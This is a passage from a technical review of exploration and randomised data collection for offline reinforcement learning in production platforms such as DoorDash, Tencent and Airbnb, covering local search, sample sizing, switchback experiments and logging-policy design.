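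This strongly supports keeping harmful actions out of a log, but it is a weak argument against exploration. Li and colleagues agree that, when the reward is correct, wider coverage improves the best policy an offline learner can find. Their result also makes the benchmark scores harder to interpret. Six of the nine NeoRL robot data sets use hopping or walking robots, whose recordings end when they fall, so some of the algorithms' apparent skill may come from staying within the data. Li and colleagues suggest measuring this by also training each algorithm on wrong rewards and comparing the results.

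### Changing the data instead of the algorithm

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) argue the opposite in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*. In their ExORL project, agents explored simulated control tasks without any task reward. The researchers then labelled the records with a particular task's reward and trained standard algorithms on them offline. An ordinary off-policy algorithm, with no special caution, matched or beat algorithms designed for offline learning. If the log contains plenty of records of an action, the learner can use them to correct a mistaken estimate of that action's value and has less need for a penalty.

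Labelling afterwards also lets one exploratory log serve several objectives, as long as the operator can calculate each reward from what it recorded. The delivery service could change the credit it gives for courier minutes and retrain without collecting new rounds.

Li and colleagues dispute the common view that data should be as exploratory as possible, and they cite ExORL as an example of that view. Their finding is compatible with ExORL's, because Yarats and colleagues used the correct reward for each task. Diverse data helps an operator more when it trusts its reward than when the reward is partly a guess, as the delivery service's credit for courier minutes would be.

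The exploration in ExORL also harmed no one, because it took place in simulation. A simulated robot that falls over can start again. A delivery service that explored as widely would make real customers wait, so small random changes around its production setting are more practical.

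## Is it enough to explore close to the production setting?

Small random changes around the production setting are enough if every step towards the best setting improves the results, but not if the operator would first have to pass through worse settings. The operator cannot tell which is the case from records collected near the production setting.

### Why small changes are attractive

Let R(x) be the average score of a dispatch round when the multiplier is x. Suppose the delivery service adds a small amount h to the multiplier in a random half of its rounds and subtracts h in the other half. What one half gains from the slope of the curve, the other half loses, so only the curvature affects the average score:

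½[R(x + h) + R(x − h)] ≈ R(x) + ½R″(x)h².

Near a peak R″ is negative, so the perturbations reduce the average reward, but halving h cuts the loss per round to a quarter. The average reward at x + h minus the average reward at x − h, divided by 2h, estimates the slope at x. The service can use this slope to decide whether to raise or lower the multiplier.

As with any fitted line, if the service halves h, it needs four times as many rounds for the same precision. Each round incurs a quarter of the loss, so the total loss stays the same. Smaller changes do spread that loss so thinly that each customer hardly notices it, which suits a platform with millions of customers.

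Wager and Xu (2019), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, developed a method of this kind for platforms that pay freelance suppliers, such as drivers. The platform randomly raises or lowers each supplier's payment by a small amount and measures the effect on their willingness to work. It then moves everyone's payment in the direction that increases profit. A model of the market corrects for competition between suppliers, because a driver who is paid more and takes more jobs leaves fewer for the others.

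In a simulation that started the payment at 30, random changes of 0.5 up or down were enough to bring it close to the best value, about 17. Wager and Xu also simulated a platform that paid everyone the same amount each day, drawn at random between 10 and 30. The platform also found a reasonable payment but lost much more profit, because many of the payments it tried were poor. Comparing payments across days also mixes their effect with that of the weather, which is the same for suppliers paid different amounts on the same day.

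Sellers already tend to experiment close to their usual prices. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024) says that real price experiments are typically small random discounts, mainly because sellers think an experiment should not leave customers worse off. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) argues that a platform may be able to make very small changes to individual fees, but that wide price swings would harm the customer experience too much.

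A slope can be valuable even if the seller uses it only once. In *Fast Revenue Maximization* (2024), a seller who knows only that half of customers buy at the current price can secure about 60% of the maximum revenue in the worst case. If the seller also knows that the slope there is no steeper than 0.1, the figure rises above 80%. The slope is also zero at the top of a low peak, so such a guarantee requires ruling out demand curves with a much higher peak elsewhere.

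### Moving in several rounds

A log collected close to the production setting supports only a small change to that setting, because predictions soon become unreliable outside the range the log covers, as they did for Douyin's bonuses. But the operator can make that change, try small variations around the new setting, and repeat.

Feng, Lahaie and colleagues (2020), in *Reserve Price Optimization for First Price Auctions*, designed this kind of search for Google's ad exchange. The reserve price is the lowest bid the seller accepts. In each round, the seller raises the current reserve by, say, 10% on one random slice of traffic and lowers it by 10% on another, then moves the reserve towards the slice with higher revenue. The search can follow the best reserve if it shifts.

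The search is guaranteed to find the best reserve only if the revenue curve has a single peak. Feng and colleagues built 20 revenue curves from one day of winning bids for 20 large publishers, and 19 had a single peak. In all their simulations, the basic search reached at least 95% of the revenue at the best reserve. These results are encouraging, but the curves depend partly on assumptions about how bidders respond to a reserve, and the search adjusts only one number.

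Learners with many settings may also need only a few rounds of deployment. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020) reports successful learning on standard simulated tasks with 5 to 10 deployments, while a common algorithm that updates continually makes half a million or more. Fewer deployments mean less work for a business that has to check each policy before launching it.

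### Tencent's five rounds

In *An Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Customized for Multi-Task Fusion*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested repeated local exploration in the short-video channel of Tencent News. For each candidate video, one model makes several predictions, such as whether the user will watch it to the end or share it. A second model chooses ten numbers that determine how much each prediction counts in the final ranking score. These numbers are the action, and the researchers rescaled each to run from −1 to 1.

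They collected data from randomly selected groups of about 2 million users each. For the first group, the system added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each number in the baseline policy's action, as before. For the second, it drew each perturbation uniformly between −0.15 and 0.15. The third group used the same narrow band over five one-day rounds. After each round, the researchers trained a new policy and centred the next day's band on it. In principle, five rounds can move a setting by 0.75, more than a third of the scale.

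The training algorithm used the band's known limits to set its penalty for leaving the data, which was zero inside the band and rose steeply outside it. A separate penalty discouraged actions whose estimated values differed across the algorithm's 24 value networks.

In a one-week live test, the policy learned from the five-round data increased valid consumption by 4.64% over an older method. Valid consumption is the number of videos a user watches for more than ten seconds in a day. IQL, the best of the other offline algorithms, increased it by 2.09%. The gains in total watching time were closer, at 1.74% and 1.15%.

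This comparison changes both the data and the algorithm. Liu and colleagues trained IQL and the other rival algorithms only on the Gaussian data, and their own algorithm only on the uniform data. So the live test cannot show how IQL would have done on the uniform data, or how much the five rounds contributed.

An offline measure of how well each policy ranks the videos users watched above those they skipped gives a partial answer. IQL scored 0.7906, the new algorithm scored 0.7941 with one batch of uniform data, and it scored 0.7953 with five rounds. About three quarters of the improvement over IQL therefore came before the researchers added repeated rounds. But the test data came from the baseline policy, so the score doesn't measure how users would respond to videos that only a new policy would show them.

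A follow-up gives reason to suspect that the algorithm mattered a lot. *An Enhanced-State Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Multi-Task Fusion* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) kept the same band and the five one-day rounds but let the model use information about each video as well as the user. This raised valid consumption by a further 3.84%. A change to the model alone can therefore have a larger effect than the 2.55-point gap between the first system and IQL.

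### How efficient is the narrow band?

According to both Tencent papers, uniform draws are about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as efficient as Gaussian noise for the same density of exploration. One check is to compare how often each kind of draw lands inside the band. A single Gaussian draw with a standard deviation of 0.2 falls within 0.15 of the baseline with probability 0.547, so all ten numbers do so with probability 0.547¹⁰, or about 0.24%. Every uniform draw lands inside, so by this measure the gain is about 420. That is a factor of 1.83 per number, and rounding it up to 2 gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for all ten.

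If we compare densities instead, the uniform draws are about 170 times as dense as the Gaussian ones at the baseline and about 2,800 times as dense in the corners of the ten-dimensional box. The claimed figure is therefore plausible as a measure of density.

Density is a poor measure of what the learner gains, however, because it ignores records outside the box, and records farther out are more useful for estimating a slope. The uniform perturbations have a standard deviation of only 0.087, so a straight-line fit needs about 5.3 times as many of them as Gaussian ones to get the same standard error. If the true relationship bends sharply, the wider records can bias a straight-line fit, and dense local data become more valuable. Which kind of noise is more informative therefore depends on the shape of the curve.

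### Did the best settings really lie inside the band?

Liu and colleagues chose the band by comparing newly trained policies with the baseline policy in the same situations. The new policies usually chose settings close to the baseline's, so the researchers treated settings farther away as having little value.

This reasoning is partly circular. A policy trained on data from near the baseline tends to stay there, whether or not better settings exist elsewhere. Tencent's previous exploration had added noise around the baseline, and Liu and colleagues criticise the earlier offline algorithms for keeping policies too close to the logged actions. The small differences they saw could be due to these limits in the data and the algorithms.

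An earlier Tencent system, BatchRL-MTF, provides evidence for this explanation. Zhang, Qi and colleagues trained it with the cautious algorithm BCQ and found that the learned policies used a narrower range of actions than the training data (*Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems*, 2022). They warned that such a learner can get stuck at a local optimum, a setting that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

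To prevent this, they collected half of the training data by drawing actions at random, independently of the current policy, and the other half by adding Gaussian noise to the current policy's actions. In a live test against a method that used the same weights for every user, the policy trained on this mixture increased time in the app by 2.216% and the rate of positive interactions, such as likes, by 9.118%. A policy trained only on the actions drawn independently of the current policy increased time in the app by 0.862% and lowered the interaction rate by 1.282%.

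Wide exploration alone was clearly worse than the mixture. But the researchers did not test a policy trained only on local noise, so we can't tell whether the wide half of the mixture helped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that too much noisy exploration harmed the user experience, but sparse data may better explain the weaker policy. Each action has twelve numbers. A uniform draw over the whole scale would come within 0.15 of a given setting on all twelve only about once in 8 billion draws, and the full data set had about 11 million interactions.

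Pinterest made wide exploration manageable by changing fewer settings. In *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) varied only the two weights that contributed most to the ranking score. They gave each weight seven evenly spaced values and, for a small share of requests, picked one of the 49 combinations at random. The weight that governs how often users see related posts ranged from 1 to 30, and its production value was 9.1.

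The policy trained on these data used an average of 11.83 for that weight. Although this average is close to the production setting, the policy must have used 15.5 or more for some requests to reach it. A band as narrow as Tencent's, relative to the whole scale, would run only from about 6.9 to 11.3, which excludes those higher values and leaves 10.7 as the only tested one.

When the researchers instead fixed the production weights at the policy's averages for all requests, the results were neutral or negative. The gains came from giving different requests different weights, so an average near the production setting is little guide to how far individual choices should go. Pinterest's scale is not directly comparable with Tencent's, and Zhou and colleagues did not test a policy confined to a narrow band. Still, their result shows that a policy trained on data from a wide range of settings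 may choose some that local exploration would have excluded.

### A curve with two peaks

Suppose that the delivery service's share of on-time rounds depends on the multiplier as follows:

| Multiplier | On-time rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 72% |
| 0.9 | 78% |
| 1.0 (production) | 80% |
| 1.1 | 78% |
| 1.2 | 72% |

The numbers are invented, but such a curve could have a simple cause. At 1.0, most orders leave quickly with their own courier. At 0.8, many orders wait to be paired with another, but the pairing frees too few couriers to make up for the delay. At 0.6, couriers carry well-planned batches of three or four orders, which leaves enough couriers free that waiting times fall again.

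Between 0.8 and 1.2, the on-time share is 80 − 200(x − 1)² percent. If the service explores within 0.05 of the production setting of 1.0, the share falls from 80% in the middle of the band to 79.5% at either edge. The slope at 1.0 is zero and every change the service tries makes the results slightly worse, so an analyst will correctly conclude that no small change helps. The next round then starts from 1.0 again and leads to the same conclusion, and more data only make the analyst more confident in it.

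A somewhat wider band doesn't help either. The service could try every value from 0.8 to 1.2, the range of DoorDash's multiplier, and still find only the peak at 1.0. Below 0.8 the curve is 86 − 350(x − 0.6)², so the on-time share rises again as x falls, but it exceeds 80% only below about 0.73. If the service had started at 0.75, the same local search would have led it down to 0.6, so with a two-peaked curve the result can depend entirely on the production setting where the search starts.

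Running 500 rounds at 0.6 would be enough to detect the gain of 6 percentage points, since the standard error of the on-time share would be about 1.6 points. A million rounds between 0.95 and 1.05 contain no evidence of it. But it is hard to know which values to try, because ten settings with five values each already have almost 10 million combinations.

*BOATS* (2024) gives a similar example for SafeOpt, an algorithm that expands its search step by step and tries only settings it predicts to be safe. In the example, settings from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 are safe, and the best is 14. When SafeOpt starts in the first region, it never reaches the second because it would have to cross the unsafe settings between them. *GoSafe* (2021) adds a stage that samples settings from the whole range to find such separate regions, with backup policies that can bring a robot back to safety. A delivery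 service can also switch back to 1.0, but some customers will already have received their orders late.

### When local rounds work

Sources differ on how common multiple peaks are. Feng and colleagues found that only one of their 20 curves had two peaks, whereas *Parameter-Adaptive Dynamic Pricing* (2025) describes demand with several peaks as more representative of real applications. Neither measured dispatch multipliers or ranking weights, so operators of those systems cannot assume a single peak.

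Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Minimax-Optimal Semiparametric Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Multimodal Revenue* that a pricing algorithm can safely concentrate on prices near its current best if revenue has one peak and falls away from it steadily enough. Wager and Xu's guarantee relies on a similar condition. Without such a condition, the algorithm must keep considering prices from the whole range and drop one only when even an optimistic estimate of its revenue is too low.

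This caution need not make learning much slower in the long run. For demand curves that are smooth up to their second derivative, the total revenue lost while learning grows roughly as T^0.6 over T customers, so ten times as many customers means about four times the total loss. Earlier work found the same rate under a single-peak assumption. But the rate leaves out constant factors, and the method that doesn't make this assumption requires showing some customers prices far from the current one.

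Several peaks can also come from mixing different conditions. Suppose reward has a single peak on dry evenings, at a multiplier of 1.0, and a single peak on rainy ones, at 0.6. The average over all evenings can still have two peaks. If the service measures the slope separately for rainy evenings, it will find from small changes that it should lower the multiplier, and repeated rounds can take it to 0.6. A policy that uses the weather may therefore avoid getting stuck at a local peak where a single setting for all conditions would.

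Even with one peak, the perturbations must be large enough to change what happens. If 1.00 and 1.02 lead to the same courier assignments, comparing them can't show which multiplier is better. The results of one round must also arrive before the next begins. Tencent could train a new policy each day because it measured rewards within a single viewing session. If the delivery service wanted to know whether customers still order three months later, five rounds would take more than a year.

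Conditions also have to stay similar long enough for a slope measured in one round to be useful in the next. The search can follow a peak that moves slowly. But if the service measures the slope during a holiday week and applies it to an ordinary one, it may move the multiplier in the wrong direction.

An operator can also start with a wide search and then narrow it. *Let the Agent Steer* (2026) describes a live search over seven ranking parameters at an online marketplace. In the first 11 rounds, the parameters varied widely and sales value averaged 2.4% below the comparison, but the results suggested that the ranking gave too little weight to clicks on unpaid listings. The operators then narrowed the range and ran 12 more rounds. Only one of these increased both sales value (by 2.6%) and advertising revenue (by 6.1%). Picking the best of 12 noisy rounds tends to exaggerate the gain, so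 the operators fixed that round's parameter values and tested them for longer.

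## How much traffic must be randomised, and in what units?

The amount of randomised traffic needed depends on the smallest effect to be detected, how noisy the outcome is and how many settings are tried. For a simple comparison of averages, a formula gives the number of records needed. But the formula assumes that records are independent, and two orders that compete for the same courier are not. The service's operator therefore also has to choose whether to randomise single requests, users, regions or blocks of time.

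### The sizing rule

Suppose a service randomly assigns n records to each of two settings. If outcomes have standard deviation σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). At the usual 5% significance level, the analyst reports an effect only if the estimated difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect δ, called 80% power, δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. So δ must equal about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

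n ≈ 16σ²/δ² records per setting.

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, call this a widely adopted rule of thumb.

Suppose the delivery service wants to detect a 1% change in revenue per round, and the standard deviation of this revenue equals its mean. Then σ/δ is 100, so the service needs 160,000 records per setting and 800,000 for all five. If it randomises 0.5% of its requests and gives the five settings equal probability, it must handle 160 million requests to collect them. Detecting a 0.5% change would take four times as many.

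The service can reduce this traffic by using its ordinary decisions as the comparison group. The other 99.5% of requests already use 1.0, so their average adds almost no error to the comparison. The service then needs only about 80,000 records at each of the other four values. Collecting them takes 80 million requests in total if all five settings share the slice equally, or 64 million if the slice leaves out 1.0. The comparison is fair only if requests enter the slice purely by chance.

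Most practical questions need more data than this first example. The figures below use the simple rule:

| What the service wants to detect | Records in the slice | Requests at a 0.5% slice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% change in average revenue, five settings | 800,000 | 160 million |
| The same change in each of fifty equally common contexts | 40 million | 8 billion |
| 1% relative change in an outcome that occurs 2% of the time | 39 million | 7.8 billion |
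| 1% change for every combination of two five-valued parameters | 4 million | 800 million |

Rare outcomes require more records because most records contain no event. An outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so detecting a 1% relative change takes about 160,000 × (1 − p)/p records per setting. This is 160,000 for an outcome that occurs half the time, but 7.8 million for one that occurs 2% of the time, such as a very late delivery.

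Extra parameters do not always require so many more records. If the service draws two parameters independently for each request, the same 800,000 records contain 160,000 at each value of each parameter, which is enough to estimate each parameter's average effect. The service needs many records of all 25 combinations only if the best value of one parameter depends on the value of the other. With ten parameters of five values each, testing every combination would take about 1.6 trillion records.

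A test also needs more traffic when it includes repeated sessions from the same users. A user who often places orders tends to do so in most of their sessions, so ten sessions from one user contain less information than one session from each of ten users. In a small worked example, Zhou, Lu and Shallah find that a test needs 949 users per group, or about 3,986 sessions. The standard formula, which treats sessions as independent, gives 1,440 sessions. Accounting for repeated sessions also lengthened a planned test on real traffic from one week to four.

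However, an analyst can use one randomised log to evaluate many policies. In an A/B test, each record helps evaluate only the policy that produced it, so testing twice as many policies takes twice as much traffic. A randomised record, by contrast, helps evaluate every policy that would have taken the logged action. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a Microsoft system built on this idea. The number of requests needed to evaluate K policies to a given precision grows only with the logarithm of K. They cite a calculation that a billion policies need about as much data as 21 A/B tests.

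The number of requests needed is also inversely proportional to the smallest probability of any action in the log. If 0.5% of traffic is randomised equally among five settings, each setting has a probability of at least 0.1%. Halving the randomised share or doubling the number of settings therefore doubles the number of requests needed.

### A few random sessions or a few random decisions in every session

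Where the randomisation falls hardly matters for single decisions, but it matters a great deal for sequences. For single decisions, the service gets the same number of random draws at 1.2 whether it randomises every decision in one session out of 200 or one decision in 200 across all sessions.

Suppose the service has ten million sessions and wants to know how many of them open with a run of rounds at 1.2:

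| Rounds at 1.2 | 0.5% of sessions fully random | 0.5% of decisions random in every session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.00000001 |

In the first design, 50,000 sessions are fully random, and each produces a given five-step sequence with probability (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125. In the second, the software chooses 1.2 in only 0.1% of decisions, so the probability that it chooses 1.2 five times in a row is 10⁻¹⁵. Both designs randomise the same number of decisions, but that sequence appears 1.6 billion times as often in the first.

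By the sizing rule, even 16 sessions are enough to detect only effects of at least one standard deviation. A learner has to pool them with sessions from similar sequences, or the service has to concentrate on fewer sequences.

One way to concentrate randomisation is to keep a random setting for several decisions. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) shows why this helps, using a simulated agent that normally moves straight down a grid. When the agent made an independent random move in up to half of its steps, it almost never left a narrow band around its usual path. It went much farther when it repeated each random move for a random number of steps.

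If the delivery service held each random setting for five rounds and still used 0.5% of its decisions for exploration, about 2,000 of the ten million sessions would start with five rounds at 1.2. But the log would contain almost no rapid changes, such as 1.2 followed by 0.8.

Scattered single changes start from situations that the production policy creates, so they show the effect of changing one decision. In a fully random session, an hour of odd settings may leave couriers in places where no sensible policy would put them. Scattering the changes also keeps any customer from getting a whole evening of random dispatch. It is probably the better design if a decision's effects end quickly.

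Exploration can also last longer than a single step but less than a whole session. For example, a session can run normally until the dinner rush and then include an hour of exploration. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) tested such periods on seven Atari games in *When should agents explore?*. Periods of several steps, but less than a whole game, gave better average results than either single random steps or whole games of exploration. With 10% of steps exploratory in both cases, one agent learned better when it explored after its reward predictions had proved wrong than when it explored at regular intervals. These agents kept learning from new play, so the results are only suggestive for an operator who collects one log and trains on it later.

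### When one order's setting affects another

An experiment has interference when the setting given to one unit changes the outcome of another. Suppose using 1.2 for an order makes it arrive two minutes sooner but ties up a courier, which delays nearby orders by three minutes in total. If the service flips a coin for each order, those delays fall equally on orders at 1.0 and at 1.2, so they cancel in the comparison, which shows a saving of two minutes. If the service then uses 1.2 for every order, the average delivery takes one minute longer, because each order saves two minutes but adds three to others.

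Randomising by customer gives a biased estimate when one customer's treatment affects others, and collecting more orders makes that estimate more precise without removing the bias. DoorDash engineers met this problem with a delivery fee that rises when couriers are scarce (Kastelman and Ramesh, 2018, *Switchback Tests and Randomized Experimentation Under Network Effects at DoorDash*). If half of the customers pay the higher fee, some of them order later, which shortens the queue for everyone. The other half then get faster deliveries without paying more, so a comparison between the two groups misses part of the benefit.

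Airbnb measured the size of such an error by running two kinds of experiment at once. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) studied an increase in the fees Airbnb charges hosts. They grouped similar listings into clusters. In a random 25% of the clusters, they assigned the fee separately to each listing, and in the rest they assigned one fee per cluster.

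When listings were assigned separately, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. At least 19.76% of this estimate came from interference. Guests who avoided a listing with the higher fee could book a similar one without it, so the difference between the two groups overstated the fee's effect. Assigning whole clusters of listings reduced this error but also greatly reduced statistical power, because there are far fewer clusters than listings.

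The choice of unit depends on where the effects of a decision end:

- **Requests** give the most records and suit decisions that affect only the current request, such as the order of a few links on a page.
- **Users** suit decisions that change habits or that would seem inconsistent if they varied between visits. The unit is then the person, however many requests that person makes.
- **Regions** suit decisions that affect shared resources such as couriers. There are fewer of them, and they differ a lot from one another.
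- **Blocks of time** let the operator compare a region with itself, but the effects of one block can run into the next.

Fairness can also rule out a unit of randomisation. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) points out that randomising by user means showing different people different prices. Randomising by item avoids this but reintroduces interference, because customers choose between items.

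In a marketplace, the operator can often randomise either buyers or sellers. Johari and Murthy (2026), in *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments*, prove that randomising the smaller side is generally better in a large, unbalanced market where each customer can book one listing, although many practitioners choose the larger side for its larger sample. With 1,000 customers and 100,000 listings, there can be at most 1,000 bookings, so most of the listings add little information. Randomising the customers also causes less interference, since they have plenty of listings to choose from. The model does not cover couriers who carry many orders in an evening.

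### Switching whole regions over time

A switchback experiment applies one randomly chosen setting to everything in a region for a block of time, then draws again for the next block. Orders that compete for the same couriers therefore get the same setting. In 2018, DoorDash typically used 30-minute blocks and regions roughly the size of a city. Its software randomised the setting separately for each combination of region and block, so each combination was one experimental unit.

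The analyst has to count these units rather than deliveries. Two weeks of two-hour blocks in one region give 168 units, or 84 for each of two settings. By the sizing rule, the test can detect only effects of about 0.44 standard deviations or more. If average delivery time varies by 10% from block to block, the smallest detectable change is about 4.4%, even if the region handles a million orders. The obvious remedy is to run the same test in many regions.

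Shorter blocks give more units but can introduce bias. Kastelman and Ramesh describe an algorithm that tends not to assign long deliveries. If it runs for only a few minutes, it can leave those deliveries for the other algorithm in the next block, and so look faster than it is. DoorDash checked whether each algorithm had handled its expected share of deliveries and restarted a test with larger units if it found bias.

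Such effects of earlier settings on later outcomes are called carryover. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the balance between switching often and letting carryover fade as a central choice in these experiments. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) works out the best balance for two settings when carryover lasts a known time. In its design, the operator flips a fair coin about once per carryover length, such as every two hours if effects last two hours, and makes the first and last blocks twice as long as the others.

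Their estimator uses an outcome only if the setting stayed the same throughout the carryover period before it. With two equally likely settings, two successive blocks both get a given setting a quarter of the time; with five, this happens one time in 25. Two weeks of two-hour blocks in one region therefore give about 42 usable pairs per setting with two settings and about 7 with five. With this estimator, testing five settings takes much more randomised traffic than the simple sizing rule implies.

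Nobody knows exactly when carryover ends. The tests in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) can show that it lasts at least a certain time, but not that it has ended. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, instead assume that carryover fades exponentially and never quite disappears. In their example, one dispatch method keeps couriers in useful places for later orders. When the experiment switches to a method that sends the nearest courier, the second method starts with well-placed couriers and looks better than it should.

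Under this assumption, the error of an ordinary switchback shrinks no faster than the inverse cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error requires an experiment at least eight times as long. Without carryover, an experiment four times as long would be enough. Hu and Wager nearly restore the faster rate by discarding outcomes from a burn-in period after each switch. If the effect of the previous setting falls by a factor of e every half hour, about 14% of it remains after one hour and 2% after two.

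This kind of burn-in period cannot deal with effects that accumulate, such as customers gradually losing trust in delivery estimates. Holtz and colleagues also consider switchbacks a poor fit for Airbnb, where a guest may visit the site for weeks before booking.

### How DoorDash collected its data

Wu and colleagues describe a DoorDash system that combines a randomised slice of traffic with a later switchback test. Before each dispatch run, about every 20 seconds, the system chooses one of five multipliers from 0.8 to 1.2 for each store, with 1.0 as the production setting. The dispatch software still makes the assignments and enforces its usual constraints.

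The engineers collected data in two rounds of about two days each, using a random 0.5% of about 4,000 regions, or some 20 regions, and drawing a new selection every two hours. In the first round, the system chose every multiplier uniformly at random. The engineers then trained a policy on the results. In the second round, the system followed that policy half the time and chose uniformly at random the other half, so the policy's preferred value had a probability of 60% and each other value 10%. This gave the engineers more data on situations that the new policy would create, while still covering every value.

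Each region had roughly ten stores per run and 4,320 runs a day. Twenty regions therefore produced 864,000 records a day, or about 1.73 million transitions (state, action, reward and next state) per two-day round. If each selection was independent, about a fifth of all regions would have taken part at least once across both rounds.

The first round gave about 346,000 records per multiplier, more than twice the 160,000 in the sizing example, but these records are far from independent. All stores in a region share one reward, the negative of a weighted sum of delivery time and extra courier time, averaged over the region. Ten stores in the same region with ten different multipliers therefore get the same reward. The round also covered only 480 combinations of region and two-hour window.

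The shared reward includes the effect of one store's decision on its neighbours, but it also makes each store's own contribution hard to identify, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The learner's task was fairly simple, however. Its network takes three inputs (the number of outstanding deliveries, the typical courier wait and a measure of courier shortage) and has only 421 parameters, which all stores share. The engineers trained it with Q-learning and a CQL penalty on poorly supported actions.

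### What the DoorDash test found

The engineers then compared the learned policy with the fixed production weight in a two-week switchback test. Every two hours, they randomly assigned about half of the 4,000 regions to each. The changes below are adjusted estimates, so they differ slightly from the raw differences between the groups:

| Measure | Production, all day | Change, all day | Change at dinner |
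|---|---|---|---|
| Batched deliveries | 47.52% | +0.495 points | +0.600 points |
| Courier active time | 1,163.0 s | −1.261 s | −1.289 s |
| Courier wait time | 277.1 s | −0.856 s | −1.030 s |
| Delivery time | 1,956.0 s | +0.972 s (not significant) | +0.869 s (not significant) |
| 20-minute lateness | 2.09% | −0.012 points (not significant) | −0.037 points |

The policy clearly increased batching, and it saved a little courier time, about 0.1% of active time and 0.3% of waiting time. The test could detect such small changes because it had about 670,000 region-blocks. For delivery time, the reported significance level implies a 95% interval from about 0.7 seconds faster to 2.7 seconds slower, so any average harm to customers was probably tiny. The improvement in dinner-time lateness is less certain, because it only just reached significance and was one of ten comparisons.

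This is good evidence that a policy trained on a small randomised slice can work across a large live system. It does not show how much the random data contributed, because the engineers did not test a policy trained on ordinary logs. They also did not compare the policy with a different fixed multiplier, such as 1.1 everywhere.

### What the DoorDash log cannot show

The log has no data on multipliers below 0.8 or above 1.2, and little on holding one value for a long time, even within that range. If the draws in the first round were independent, a store's average multiplier over a two-hour window of 360 runs would nearly always have been between 0.98 and 1.02. A store that stays at 1.2 all evening could run short of couriers in a way that would not show up in a few scattered minutes at 1.2. The switchback test did cover sustained use of the policy's own choices, but only for up to two hours,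 the length of each block.

Neither captures slower effects. With a discount factor of 0.99, the learner looks ahead only about 33 minutes. If a customer stopped ordering after several late dinners, or a courier moved to another company, the results would change weeks later, in blocks with either setting.

The data also cannot show what happens when every region changes at once. About 99.5% of regions kept the production weight during collection, and about half did even in the test. Couriers near a boundary could work on either side, and a nationwide change might alter how many people choose to deliver.

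Wu and colleagues say they kept the randomised slice small to limit the possible effect on users, but they report no measurements of lateness, cancellations or courier time during collection. The regions that took part were chosen at random, so the engineers could have compared them with the rest. With 480 region-windows in a round, this comparison would have had 80% power to detect harm only if it was at least 0.13 standard deviations of the regional average, so it could easily have missed a smaller increase in late deliveries.

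## Which settings should the randomised traffic try?

An operator that has decided how much traffic to randomise must also choose how often to try each setting in it. Equal shares are simplest, and they are best if the operator knows nothing about the settings or the policies it will later evaluate. Most operators have some idea of both, so Douglas and colleagues design the behaviour policy by working out which probabilities make off-policy evaluation most accurate.

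### Reward and coverage

Their analysis covers single decisions with a reward of 1 or 0, such as whether a listener plays a recommended song, and it uses the inverse propensity estimator. The estimator's mean squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, and with full support the bias is zero. For n records in one context, the variance is

(1/n) × [ Σₐ π(a)² r(a) / π₀(a) − V² ],

where r(a) is the reward rate of action a and V is the target policy's value. The operator controls only π₀(a). An action adds a lot of variance if the target policy takes it often, it succeeds often and the log rarely contains it. Success matters because a record with a reward of 0 adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its weight, so a large weight does harm only when the action succeeds.

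Douglas and colleagues call the result a reward–coverage tradeoff. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%. The best logging policy takes the first action in 96% of decisions if the target policy takes it in 90%, and in 25% if the target policy takes it in only 10%.

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one action to another must leave the variance unchanged. That happens when π(a)² r(a) / π₀(a)² is the same for every action, which gives

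π₀(a) proportional to π(a) × √r(a).

Suppose two songs have reward rates of 0.04 and 0.16, and the target policy plays each half the time. The square roots of the rates are 0.2 and 0.4, so the best log comes from playing the first song one third of the time and the second two thirds. The term in square brackets is then 0.08, compared with 0.09 if the operator ran the target policy itself, so the designed log needs about 11% fewer records. Its average reward is also higher, at 12% instead of 10%. Douglas and colleagues prove that, with known reward rates, the designed log never needs more records or earns a lower average reward than running the target policy. If the target policy is deterministic, there is no gain, because the best log then comes from running the target policy itself.

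The rule's traffic split depends on how the operator scores outcomes. Suppose two dispatch settings deliver on time in 96% and 84% of rounds. If the service scores on-time rounds as 1 and late rounds as 0, the rule gives the settings 52% and 48% of the traffic. If it reverses the scores, the average scores are 0.04 and 0.16, and the second setting gets two thirds of the traffic, even though both scoring methods contain the same information. With a doubly robust estimator and an accurate reward model, the variance of the reward replaces r(a) in the formula, and both methods give a split of about 35% and 65%.

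### What the operator knows beforehand

An operator that knew every reward rate exactly could calculate the target policy's value without a log. In practice it has only rough estimates, but these can be enough to choose good probabilities. If the estimates are wrong, the evaluation becomes less precise but remains unbiased, as long as every relevant action has some chance of being chosen. If the operator had swapped the two songs' rates by mistake, it would have needed 39% more records than with equal shares.

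For the two songs, the best shares under different states of knowledge are:

| Known in advance | Best behaviour policy | First song | Second song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Uniform | 50% | 50% |
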